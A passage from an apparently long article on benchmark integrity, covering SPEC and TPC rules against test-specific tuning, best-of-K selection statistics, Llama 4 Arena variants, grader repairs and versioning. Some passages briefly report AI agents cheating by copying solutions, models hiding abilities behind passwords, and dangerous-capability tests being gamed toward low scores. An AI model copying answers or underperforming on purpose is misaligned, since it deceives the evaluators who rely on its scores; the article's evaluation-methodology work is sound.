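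The evaluator can still withdraw the passes, because a copied answer is not evidence of ability. But recording a zero would imply that the model couldn't do the task, and the old run doesn't show that either. The fair remedy is to run every model again with the rule in the prompt. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes a similar remedy for one entrant. After clarifying its time limits, Terminal-Bench asked the developers of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit their scores using the correct limits. They did, and OB-1 returned to first place.

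## Tuning to the test and choosing rules after seeing scores

A developer can game a benchmark without its model cheating or anyone breaking a written rule. The developer can add features that help only on the benchmark, or try many reasonable set-ups and report the one with the highest score. This kind of gaming is hard to spot because each decision may have a good reason. People who measure computer speed met both problems long before AI developers did and wrote detailed rules about them.

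### What SPEC allows a compiler to do

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes benchmarks for computer processors. To score its machine, a company gets the source code of real programs, turns it into machine instructions with a compiler of its choice, and times the programs. A good compiler optimizes the code, for example by leaving out a calculation whose result the program never uses. Customers benefit from such optimizations, so SPEC permits them. But a compiler's developers could study SPEC's programs and add an optimization that speeds up only those.

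Under SPEC's (2020) rules for SPEC CPU 2017, a collection of 43 benchmarks, every published result counts as a claim that the methods behind it meet certain conditions. These rules carry over to AI benchmarks quite easily.

| SPEC's condition for an optimization | The same condition for a prompt or harness |
|---|---|
| **It generates correct code for more programs than SPEC's own** | The model still gives correct results with it on other tasks |
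| **It speeds up a wider class of programs** | It raises the success rate on other tasks of the same kind |
| **The vendor recommends it for that wider class** | The developer recommends it to customers for such tasks |
| **It is generally available, documented and supported** | Customers can get it, with instructions and support |
| **It is safe, if the tester uses it for the standard "base" score** | It assumes nothing about a task that could be false |

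Suppose a developer adds two sentences to the prompt for a benchmark that contains the invented `average()` task. The first is "Check that your function handles empty lists." This is good advice in almost any Python project, and it would probably meet all five conditions if the developer also put it in its coding product. The second is "Return 0 for an empty list." This raises the score if the hidden tests require 0, but it produces wrong code in a project where the function should return `None` or raise an error, so it fails the first condition.

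SPEC bans a very similar practice, the use of assertion flags, from base scores. These flags tell the compiler a fact about the program that it did not work out from the code. If the fact is false for another program, that program could crash or give wrong answers. SPEC also forbids optimization settings that contain the names of a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines. A harness that looked for a file found only in one benchmark's tasks, and then switched strategy, would go against the purpose of that rule.

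Some instructions are legitimate even though they help only on the benchmark. "Write your final answer on the last line" is useless to most customers, so it fails the second condition. But if the grader reads only the last line, the instruction prevents correct answers from being marked wrong. SPEC makes a similar exception for portability flags, which are settings a program needs to build and run correctly on a particular machine. These flags can differ between programs, but SPEC's committee must approve them and normally refuses any that aren't essential. An evaluator could likewise allow formatting instructions that explain how to submit an answer without helping to find it.

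SPEC also separates two levels of tuning. For the base score, the tester must use the same settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language. For the optional "peak" score, the tester can tune the settings for each program, but must publish the base score too. Under these rules, OpenAI's WebArena prompts, which include tips for each website, would count as peak tuning, and OpenAI would also have to publish a score from one general prompt.

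SPEC lets each company use its own compiler, so a base score measures the machine and the compiler together. The base score therefore isn't a precedent for making every AI model use the same harness. heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years* reports that SPEC CPU 2026, the successor with 52 benchmarks, keeps the distinction between base and peak.

### The Intel compiler

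In February 2024, SPEC applied these rules to Intel, one of its largest vendors. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported that SPEC had added a note to published results that used Intel's compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reported that SPEC had marked more than 2,600 results, mostly for one generation of Intel's server processors.

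The optimization affected xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into other formats. According to the note, reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a change with "narrow applicability". SPEC cited the rule that contains the conditions in the table. It left the old results in its database for reference and said it would publish no more results that used the optimization.

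TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* cites an estimate by the technology site Phoronix that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by 9% for speed and about 4% for throughput. SPEC calculates the overall score as a geometric mean, multiplying the speed ratios of the ten integer programs and taking the tenth root. If only xalancbmk changed, it would have to run 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4, times as fast to raise the overall score by 9%.

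ServeTheHome compared an affected result with one from a newer, faster Intel processor and a compiler version without the optimization. The newer system was slower on xalancbmk but faster on the other nine programs. The two servers came from different manufacturers, so the comparison is only an illustration, but this pattern is what one would expect if the old xalancbmk score came from the compiler rather than the chip.

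Intel told TechRadar that it respected the decision. It had already removed the optimization from a later version of the compiler. A reader of ServeTheHome objected that the optimization might also help other programs that contain the same pattern of code. That is possible, but SPEC's rules require the tester to be able to make a credible public claim that real applications may benefit. The possibility that some other program might run faster is a weak basis for that claim.

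The affected result in ServeTheHome's comparison came from the server maker HPE, which may simply have used the compiler that Intel supplied. Similarly, an AI evaluator that uses a developer's harness also adopts any tuning it contains, even if the evaluator has no stake in the score.

How much a developer can raise a model's total by tuning it to a few tasks depends on how the benchmark combines results. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put its model first on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The median model among 4,507 would need 13 tasks if the leaderboard averages scores, and 22 if it averages win rates, the share of rivals that the model beats on each task. When scores are averaged, a huge gain on one task can make up for poor scores on others. Win rates limit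 that gain because a model can do no better on a task than beat every rival. The calculation assumes that training on a task always puts the model first on it. A model already near the top would need fewer tasks.

### The TPC's ban on "benchmark specials"

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), whose members are computer and software companies, publishes benchmarks for database systems. According to Tech Monitor, it tightened its rules after the research firm Standish Group claimed that Oracle had exaggerated its results on the TPC-A benchmark. Some manufacturers had used special switches during tests to improve their scores. The TPC banned such "benchmark specials" and made independent audits compulsory.

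The specification for TPC-C, a later benchmark that simulates a wholesale supplier's order processing, defines specials as "implementations that improve benchmark results but not real-world performance or pricing". TPC (2010) lists eight questions for recognizing one.

| The TPC's question | Applied to a prompt or harness |
|---|---|
| **Is it generally available, documented and supported?** | Can customers use the same prompt and harness? |
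| **Do restrictions limit its use beyond the benchmark?** | Does it work only with the benchmark's file layout or commands? |
| **Is it poorly integrated into the larger product?** | Is it a separate script that the product doesn't include? |
| **Does it exploit the benchmark's limited nature?** | Does it rely on something that is true of these tasks but not of real work? |
| **Does the vendor discourage its use?** | Does the developer advise customers against it, or never mention it? |
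| **Does it require uncommon sophistication from users?** | Would a customer need a specialist to set it up? |
| **Is the pricing unusual?** | Does the run depend on a price or budget that customers don't get? |
| **Do customers use it, or will they?** | Do people use it for the kind of work that the benchmark represents? |

No single answer decides whether something is a special. The TPC asks whether the "clear preponderance" of the evidence points to one, and expressly doesn't require certainty. Anyone who publishes a SPEC result, by contrast, claims that it meets every applicable condition on SPEC's list.

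A hypothetical harness attempts each bug eight times and submits the fix that passes the most tests written by the model itself. The developer sells it as part of its product, documents it, and lets customers run it on any Python project, but it costs eight times as much as a single attempt, and few customers have used it so far. The evidence is mixed, so the harness is not a benchmark special by the TPC's standard. It would be one if the developer had noticed that every bug in the benchmark involves only one function, and made the harness stop reading the code once it found a faulty function. That would exploit the benchmark's limited nature, because a customer's bug may involve several functions.

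These older rules are less useful for tuning that happens in training, because an expert can inspect a compiler or a harness, but nobody can tell by inspecting a model which examples taught it to do well on a benchmark. Gordienko and colleagues distinguish training on the test set, which uses the benchmark's own questions, from training on the test task, which uses only knowledge of what the benchmark asks. A developer who trains a model on thousands of home-made puzzles in a benchmark's format has trained only on the test task. If the model then does equally well on similar problems in a different format, the training probably taught it something general.

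### The best of ten equal variants

Selection can raise a score even when nobody tunes anything. Suppose a developer writes ten equally good prompts. The model would average 70% with each prompt over many runs, but the score from a single run varies by chance. The developer runs each prompt once and reports the highest score.

Let *K* be the number of variants and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each score. The expected gain from reporting the best one is

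E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*_K)] · σ

where each *Z* is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The formula assumes that the variants are equally good, that luck with one prompt says nothing about luck with another, and that the noise is normal.

For *K* = 10, if Φ(*z*) is the probability that one draw falls below *z*, then the probability that all ten do is Φ(*z*)¹⁰. This equals one half when Φ(*z*) is about 0.933, or *z* is about 1.5, so half the time the best of ten draws is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. The average is slightly higher, at 1.54. With σ = 2 points, the expected gain is 1.54 × 2, or about 3.1 points, so the developer can expect to report 73.1% for a model whose true score is 70%.

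| Variants tried | E[max] | Expected gain if σ = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| **3** | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| **10** | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| **27** | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| **100** | 2.51 | 5.0 |

With ten attempts, luck alone could therefore produce a gain as large as those that papers often present as advances. The first few attempts add the most. Testing a hundred versions, the Hacker News commenter's example of gaming, adds only about two points more than testing ten.

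In practice, the assumptions hold only roughly. Scores on the same tasks are often correlated, which reduces the gain from picking the highest one. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, the gain from picking the best of ten variants would halve to about 1.5 points.

Variants also differ in real quality, so choosing the best one is a normal part of development. Suppose the true scores of the ten prompts vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, on top of the 2 points of noise. The winner will score about 3.4 points above the average prompt, but only about 0.7 points of that lead is real. The developer is right to use the winning prompt but should report its score from a fresh run, which would on average remove the part that came from luck.

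### Choosing graders and exclusions

Choosing among graders or exclusions has the same effect as choosing among prompts, and it doesn't even require new runs. Suppose an evaluator has finished testing a model and still has to make four decisions:

- whether to drop tasks that reviewers found ambiguous;
- whether to accept answers that differ from the key only by rounding;
- whether to repeat attempts that ran out of memory;
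- whether to count attempts that finished just after the time limit.

Suppose an evaluator must make four decisions, each with two defensible options, and the model scores 1.5 points higher under one option than the other. An evaluator who doesn't know the scores will pick the higher-scoring option about half the time. One who checks the scores first and always picks the higher option will report a score 3 points higher on average (4 × 0.75), if the effects are additive. A critic who examined each decision separately might find nothing wrong, but the score influenced all four, much as it influences which items get checked when a developer audits only its own model's failures.

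A single exclusion can change a study's conclusion. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much prompt wording affects scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Four prompts gave accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off before the model answered. Messing excluded that prompt and found that prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

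The exclusion is reasonable because the fifth prompt changed the answer format as well as the wording. But a researcher could have used this one choice to argue either that prompts hardly matter or that they matter enormously. Messing reports both figures, so readers can see how much the exclusion changes the result.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about selection was over Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. It centred on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 17-point lead over another wins about 52% of the time.

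The site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release, ten from Google in the first three months of 2025, and none from academic labs. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after the site seemed to be showing their model to users less often than others.

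They also tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Both scores had margins of error of about 21 points, so the gap is ordinary noise. If those are 95% margins, σ is about 11 points, and reporting the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In that case, the developer would also learn something about which version voters prefer.

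The paper's simulation of larger numbers of variants is harder to use because it is reported as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

Messing used 4,676 Arena matches to estimate how much of the gain comes from noise alone. The table shows the expected gain from reporting the best of 27 equally good variants, first with 163 matches per model, the median in that sample, and then with 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live site. It also covers leaderboards where AI judges replace human voters.

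| Who judges the answers | Gain in the sample | Projected gain with 3,464 votes |
|---|---|---|
| **Human voters** | 45 points | 10 points |
| **One AI judge with one prompt** | 56 points | 41 points |
| **Three AI judges with five prompts, averaged** | 32 points | 7 points |

More votes average out the luck of which people and prompts a model is assigned, but not the quirks of a single AI judge, which affect every match. A developer can therefore still gain 41 points by selection on a leaderboard with thousands of comparisons. Averaging over several judges and prompts removes most of that gain.

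If Meta's Llama 4 variants had all been equally good, luck would have added only about 10 points, the figure for human voters, by the time the winner had a typical number of votes. A much bigger advantage would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants. Outsiders can't calculate the actual gain because they don't have the private variants' scores.

Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard. This version was optimized for conversation and was not the model Meta released. Meta disclosed this in its launch material, but someone who chose the model because of its rank would have downloaded a different one. SPEC's rules would not allow such a result, because they require that customers be able to obtain what the tester measured.

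Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This misleads readers even when the scores contain no noise. Suppose one version scores 70 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 62 and 68. A launch table that shows 70 and 68 describes a model that nobody has built. SPEC's rules forbid the same trick. In their example, a compiler patch speeds up one program and slows down another, and a tester may not compile the first with the patch and the second without it.

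Meta denied having trained its models on test sets. That denial doesn't conflict with LeCun's account, because he described selection, not contamination. A developer can pick a different version of a model for every benchmark without training on any test questions.

### Fixing the rules beforehand

The most direct remedy is to write down the prompt, harness, grader, exclusions and number of runs before anyone sees a score. The evaluator then has only one variant to report, so the expected gain from selection is zero.

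SPEC does this for repeated runs. A tester can run each program two or three times, and SPEC's software takes the slower of two runs or the median of three, so one lucky run can't become the result. All the runs behind a published result must also come from one continuous session, so a tester can't combine the best parts of several sessions.

A rule fixed in advance works only if it leaves little to decide later. "We will exclude broken tasks" still lets the evaluator choose which tasks to call broken after seeing which models failed them. The evaluator has much less discretion under a rule such as "We will exclude a task if two reviewers, who have not seen any model's results, agree that its instructions contradict its test."

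The main objection to committing to rules in advance is that people often discover faults only by reading the runs. An evaluator who had committed to LegalBench's original grader would have had to keep marking correct tax answers wrong because they included cents. Keeping such a fault for the sake of procedure would make the score less accurate.

An evaluator can decide in advance who will rule on unexpected faults, and keep the models' names and scores from that person. The evaluator can also look for faults in one batch of runs, write the new rule, and then apply it to a fresh batch from every model. SPEC keeps the right to change or remove benchmarks and to require new tests. Testers follow the rules posted on the day they test, and SPEC announces a transition period when it makes a substantive change, so it is clear which rule applies to a result.

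### Held-out tasks

Developers need to compare variants, so a complete ban would be impractical. They can compare them on practice tasks and then run the winner once on held-out tasks that played no part in the choice. In the example with ten equal prompts, the winner's 3.1-point advantage would on average disappear on the held-out tasks, because luck on one set doesn't carry over to the other.

SPEC has a similar rule for compilers that learn from a trial run of a program. The trial can use only the training input that SPEC supplies, and the timed run uses a different input. SPEC allows this tuning for the peak score but not for the base score.

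Held-out tasks lose their value if the developer keeps checking them. Someone who tests ten prompts on the held-out set and reports the best has turned it into a second practice set. Gordienko and colleagues mention one defence, the Ladder, which Hardt and Blum proposed in 2015. With the Ladder, a leaderboard gives a developer a new score only when a submission beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin, so the developer learns little from small, lucky improvements.

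Like the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games, held-out tasks can't reveal tuning to something that all of a benchmark's tasks share. If every hidden test in a coding benchmark requires 0 for an empty list, the instruction "Return 0 for an empty list" will help as much on the held-out tasks as on the practice ones.

### Reporting every variant

If a developer publishes all ten scores, readers can see that they cluster around 70% and that the 73% was the luckiest. Publishing just the number of attempts also helps, because a reader who knows that 73% was the best of ten, and that σ is about 2 points, can work out that selection might account for the last 3 points.

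Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to permanently publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and to forbid developers from retracting scores. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before its release, but propose a public limit on the number of variants, for example three per developer at a time.

Limiting how many variants a developer can test at once would help less than it seems to, because it doesn't limit the total. The expected gain is 0.85σ for three equally good variants and 2.00σ for 27, but a developer could still test 27 in nine rounds of three. Publishing every score would solve this, because readers would see all 27.

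Averaging also helps when a developer can't publish everything. If an evaluator scores every variant with four prompts whose errors are independent and averages the results, σ falls from 2 points to 1, and the gain from picking the best of ten falls from 3.1 points to 1.5. But the evaluator has to choose the four prompts beforehand; otherwise the developer can select among sets of prompts instead.

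## Deciding whether a change is acceptable and publishing it

The rules of SPEC and the TPC are a good starting point for judging a new prompt or harness, but they weren't written for answer keys, refusals or clarifying questions. The seven questions below combine requirements from several sources, none of which includes all seven.

1. Does the change follow from the benchmark's stated purpose? Hamin and Edelman define cheating by the gap between what a task is intended to measure and its implementation, and a correction should narrow that gap.
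2. Has someone documented the defect? Xiao and Cai require evidence that others can check, including a case that shows the fault.
3. Did reviewers look for errors in both directions, and does the new rule apply to every model? Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a search for both false passes and false failures. Hamin and Edelman recommend standard restrictions for each benchmark, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.
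4. Does the benefit exist outside the benchmark? SPEC and the TPC both ask this about tuning.
5. Did the evaluator fix the rule before seeing the scores? METR's guidelines on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, have evaluators work on practice tasks before the final test.
6. Did someone without a stake approve the change? The TPC made independent audits compulsory, and METR's guidelines provide for a third party to review the evaluator's decisions.
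7. Can readers see the old score? SPEC requires a base score beside every peak score, and Xiao and Cai publish their results under both graders.

### Which failures disclosure can cure

A rule can look wrong and still follow from a benchmark's purpose. FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's code. In one task, the model must write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning the program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but the solution scores zero because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` might affect only the first line.

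That zero would be a false failure on a benchmark that tests only whether code works, but FrontierCode tests whether code meets the maintainers' standards, so accepting the solution would make the score less accurate. A change that doesn't fit a benchmark's purpose can't be a correction, even if its author fully discloses it. The author can still publish the changed version as a separate benchmark under a different name.

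A change also has to wait if nobody has documented the defect, because readers have nothing to check. For a coding task, citing the project developers' original fix isn't enough. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that reviews often found edge cases that such fixes missed, and that the benchmark's reference solution differs from the original in 80% of tasks.

Each FrontierCode task's author tests whether the grader is too weak or too strict. The author first tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy programmer might, which the grader should reject. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, which the grader should accept.

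Some faults would probably never be found without such a search, because no developer gains by reporting them. In one task in WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work, the agent must schedule requests no more than an hour apart. Xiao and Cai gave the grader a schedule with a two-hour gap, and the grader accepted it because its limit was 24 hours. Any model that made this mistake would get a false pass.

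If an evaluator checked only for wrongly failed answers, or applied a new rule to only one model, disclosing this doesn't fix the results. Readers still won't know how many false passes remain or what the other models would have scored. The evaluator has to check the passes too, or run the other models under the same rule.

Whether a change helps outside the benchmark matters only if it alters what a model sees or can do. A repaired answer key gives the model no help, so there is no benefit to look for elsewhere. If a prompt or harness feature helps only on the benchmark, the gain doesn't show greater ability, even if the feature is disclosed. Instructions that only explain how to submit an answer are the exception.

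A rule written too late is easier to fix. The evaluator can disclose when it was written and how many alternatives were tried, then apply it to new runs. The AI security lab Irregular does things in the right order with FrontierCyber, a benchmark in which models try to break into real systems. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that Irregular rates each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it, then checks the rating against the results. The rating may be wrong, but nobody could have chosen it to make a particular model's successes look harder.

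The problem of a financial interest can also be overcome if outsiders can repeat the check. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to reject SWE-bench Verified, since leaked tasks can make rival models look better. OpenAI's example of a test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention is still convincing, because anyone can read the test. Disclosure helps much less if a change depends on private judgement, such as a developer's opinion that its own model's questions were useful.

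A missing score on the old version is the easiest problem to fix, since the evaluator only has to publish it. If the evaluator never ran the old version, someone has to run it while the model is still available.

### Five cases

The table applies the tests to cases from earlier sections. The refusals column covers Claude Fable 5, whose blocked questions went to Opus 4.8.

| Test | "Do not ask" instruction | Decimal-point repair | Refusals passed to another model | ARC-AGI-3 adapter | Best-of-*K* reporting |
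|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows from the purpose** | For unattended work | Yes | For testing the product | For testing a model with its provider's features | No |
| **Defect documented** | Only if transcripts show why the model asked | Yes | Yes, the service records refusals | Partly, since the two settings changed together | There is no defect |
| **Both directions, every model** | Only if every model gets the line | Yes | Only models with a fallback can gain | Only models with an adapter can gain | Only if all get *K* tries |
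| **Benefit outside the benchmark** | Only if the product includes the line | Doesn't apply | Yes, with the fallback enabled | Yes | Only for real differences between variants |
| **Rule fixed first** | Usually not | The fault was already known | Matters less if both scores appear | Yes, for GPT-6 Astra | No |
| **Approval without a stake** | Not if the developer decides alone | Anyone can check it | Vals AI chose the method | ARC Prize ran the test | No |
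| **Old score visible** | Not in OpenAI's WebArena notes | Yes | Yes at Vals AI | Yes at ARC Prize, but not in OpenAI's launch table | Only if all variants appear |
| **Result** | Acceptable for unattended work, with conditions | Replace the old score | Publish as a product score | Publish as a second score | Reject, and run the winner again |

Only the decimal-point repair justifies replacing the old score. Earlier work had already reported the fault, and Xiao and Cai measured its effect. Readers can redo their calculation by hand, so Xiao's possible interest in the result matters little. Xiao works at Amazon Web Services, which sells access to other companies' AI models.

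Whether the "do not ask" instruction is acceptable depends most on what the benchmark is for. Cognition wants FrontierCode 2.0 to reward agents that work "without repeated corrections or clarifications". An instruction that discourages questions would suit that purpose, although "repeated" could still allow one necessary question. The same instruction would be wrong for a benchmark that measures how well a model works with its user.

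Best-of-*K* reporting fails because it doesn't repair anything. Scoring a product that makes *K* attempts at each task and chooses one without seeing the answer key is different, because customers get the benefit of the extra attempts. That score can be legitimate if the developer also reports the cost.

### Where the tests disagree

A change can help customers and still defeat a benchmark's purpose. In some FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code, and the same bug exists in a related part. Cognition expects a thorough model to find and fix both. Suppose a developer adds "Check whether the same bug occurs elsewhere" to the prompt. This is good advice on almost any project, but the benchmark no longer tests whether the model would check without being told. For any score published under the benchmark's name, the benchmark's purpose should take priority over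 helping customers. A developer that puts the sentence in its product can report a separate product score.

Documenting a defect and setting the rule in advance also conflict, because evaluators often find faults only by reading the runs. Checking practice tasks can reveal faults that occur throughout a benchmark, such as a grader that deletes decimal points, but not a wrong answer in the key for a single final task. For an error like that, good documentation should count for more than timing, since a wrong tax calculation is wrong no matter when someone noticed it. Timing matters more for choices with several defensible options, such as whether to count attempts that finished just after the time limit.

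Keeping tasks secret makes documentation harder. Lu and colleagues don't plan to release FrontierCode's tasks, to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't inspect a task they suspect is faulty. Publishing a complete example of the fault would expose the task. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests agents on existing benchmarks, partly solves this problem. On pages such as *TAU-bench Airline*, it publishes encrypted records of its runs, with instructions for decrypting them. Reviewers can read the records, but software that collects web pages for training data will probably get only unreadable text.

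The people who know most about a fault are often those whose model lost points because of it. An Anthropic researcher found that the CORE-Bench grader mishandled rounding, and OpenAI worked out why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. Ignoring interested parties would have left both problems in place for longer. Their evidence should count as much as anyone's, but someone else should decide questions of judgement, such as whether a model needed the reasoning that the harness discarded.

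Even showing the old score can mislead readers. The old LegalBench grader gave three models about 9% on a tax task that they mostly solved, and someone could quote that figure as evidence that AI models can't calculate taxes. An evaluator who publishes an old score that is plainly wrong should explain the fault beside it, so that readers don't treat the score as another valid result.

### Who may change the rules

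Some people would let only a benchmark's owner change its rules, mainly because each optional repair doubles the number of possible versions. Ten optional repairs allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, so two honest, careful evaluators could easily end up with different tests. An owner can hear complaints from all developers, make one decision and publish one new version. SPEC works this way, and thousands of results from competing companies follow the same rules.

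This arrangement depends on an owner who is active and reasonably impartial. Maintainers may lose interest or move on, as HAL's did when they paused adding new models to study agents' reliability instead. An owner can also have a stake in the results. FrontierCode's owner, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin, and the benchmark ranks SWE-2, which appears to be one of Cognition's own models. SWE-2 came third of eight models on FrontierCode 1.1 and sixth on 2.0, so there is no sign that Cognition designed the new version to favour it. But when tasks are private, outsiders can't inspect them and have to rely on indirect evidence like these rankings.

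Others argue that evaluators should repair whatever is plainly wrong, because they are responsible for the numbers they publish. To stop agents from copying solutions in SWE-bench Pro, CAIS blocks access to GitHub and hides each project's history until the tests run. CAIS warns that the official copies of the tasks may still have the loophole. If it had waited for an official repair, it would have had to publish scores it had good reason to distrust, or none at all.

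Agreeing on what is plainly wrong is difficult. The two reviews in OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro audit disagreed in about a quarter of cases. Evaluators can also agree on a fault and repair it differently. CAIS and Poolside were both trying to close the same loophole, but CAIS blocks GitHub while Poolside only removed the leaked history, so their scores come from different tests.

A more permissive view would let anyone change the rules as long as they publish the scores under both the original and the changed rules. People wouldn't have to agree on what the benchmark is for. A company that runs agents overnight could use the score from the prompt that forbids questions, while one whose programmers work alongside the model could ignore it. Nobody would need the owner's permission, and readers could see from a large difference between the scores that the rule matters.

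However, publishing both scores doesn't reveal how the new rule was chosen. If a developer tries ten prompts and publishes the original score next to the best new one, readers can't see the other nine attempts. Many readers also see only the headline, as happened with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

Each view is right about a different kind of change, and the most important difference is how easily a reader can undo each one. Anyone should be free to rescore stored responses with a documented grader repair, since a reader who disagrees can rescore them with the old grader. An evaluator who closes a loophole should label the scores as coming from an amended version and send the repair to the benchmark's owner. Only the owner should change what the benchmark is meant to measure while keeping its name, because readers will assume it still measures the same thing.

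### When a developer prefers a low score

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, can delay a model's release or require its developer to add safeguards, so the developer may prefer a low score. The Decoder notes that results from tests like SWE-bench Pro are used both to compare products and to assess safety under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

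METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines sort a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. METR called the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation using them, and they are now mainly of historical interest.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| **Spurious** | The model waits for approval that nobody will give | Fix it, even during the final test |
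| **Real** | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then leave any failures in the final test |
| **Tradeoff** | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on practice tasks and accept what remains |

METR classes a failure as spurious if the model tries to ask a human for clarification when nobody is available to answer. Refusals on ethical grounds are also spurious, because a small amount of further training would probably remove them. The evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

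This reverses the judgement on the "do not ask" instruction. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 60 or more. The invented model A, which asked questions on 28 of 100 tasks, scores 54 under the published rules and so needs no extra safeguards. It scores 66 if questions are forbidden, and 82 if the evaluator counts all 28 runs as successes. The 82 is too high, since A solves only 75 tasks with full information. But an overestimate leads to unnecessary safeguards, whereas a score of 54 could lead the developer to release a dangerous model without them. A developer who insists on the published rules may therefore be gaming the test.

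METR's guidelines also warn researchers not to use their discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat to lower the total score. They treat a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. An evaluator with several versions of a model or harness should use the one that performs best. This would inflate the score through luck in a product comparison, but in a safety test the same error is on the cautious side.

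The question about benefits outside the benchmark also changes. METR wanted to know what someone could achieve with a model after stealing it, training it further or finding a clever prompt, so a prompt that no customer will receive is acceptable if a determined attacker could write one like it.

Independent review is more important because a developer can make a model look weak in ways that are hard to detect. METR suggested that a third party read the transcripts of the final test and confirm that each failure had an acceptable explanation. It also suggested testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators fail to uncover an ability they know is there, their low scores for other models deserve less trust.

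One part of this advice does not fit well with METR's later practice of counting cheating runs as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a far shorter time horizon than counting them as successes. The guidelines do allow evaluators to exclude a high-scoring task when the model has memorized a solution, but only after collecting specific evidence of memorization. Requiring evidence for each run would also work for cheating. METR published the higher figures for Sol too, so readers who worry about an underestimate can see how much the rule changed the result.

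### Version numbers and change logs

An acceptable change can still mislead if readers don't know which scores it affects. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test in its index of coding agents. The Decoder reports that the score of Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, which required no change to Codex or the model. Someone who compared the two scores without knowing about the replacement would mistake the increase for progress.

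A version number prevents this mistake. Cognition's FrontierCode 1.1 changed how the benchmark treats internet access. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the new version distinguishes legitimate internet use from consulting a source that contains the solution, and gives zero to runs flagged for the latter. Although the revision is small, Cognition gave it a new version number, so Epoch AI can restrict its chart to results from 1.1 and list FrontierCode 2.0 separately.

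Versions are even more useful for individual tasks. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes semantic versioning of tasks, a software convention in which the position of the changed number shows the size of the change. For example, a task could go from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 when its grader is corrected, and to 2.0.0 when its instructions change. Evaluators could then tell which tasks they can rescore and which they must rerun. If the instructions of 3 tasks out of 100 change, an evaluator with 20 models and five attempts per task needs 300 new runs instead of 10,000.

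Some benchmarks change even when nobody edits them. FrontierCyber uses real phones, databases and networks. These receive security updates, and a secret flaw in them can become public from one week to the next. Help Net Security reports that each evaluation therefore refers to a dated snapshot of the challenges, system versions, goals, set-ups, checks and scoring rules.

Readers can use a change log to understand what a benchmark's scores mean. HAL's page for TAU-bench Airline, a test of customer service agents, has an entry for 8 December 2025 recording the removal of all results from a harness called the Few Shot agent. The harness's file of demonstrations for the model contained examples from the test itself. In the entry, HAL identifies the faulty component, explains why it made the results invalid, refers readers to a paper for technical details and states which harness the remaining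 results use.

The entry doesn't list the scores that HAL removed. Someone who had cited one would learn that it was invalid, but not how inflated it might have been. SPEC instead left the Intel results in its database with a note, which is better for people who need to trace an old claim. HAL's approach protects people who glance at a ranking. A leaderboard can serve both groups by moving withdrawn scores to a separate page.

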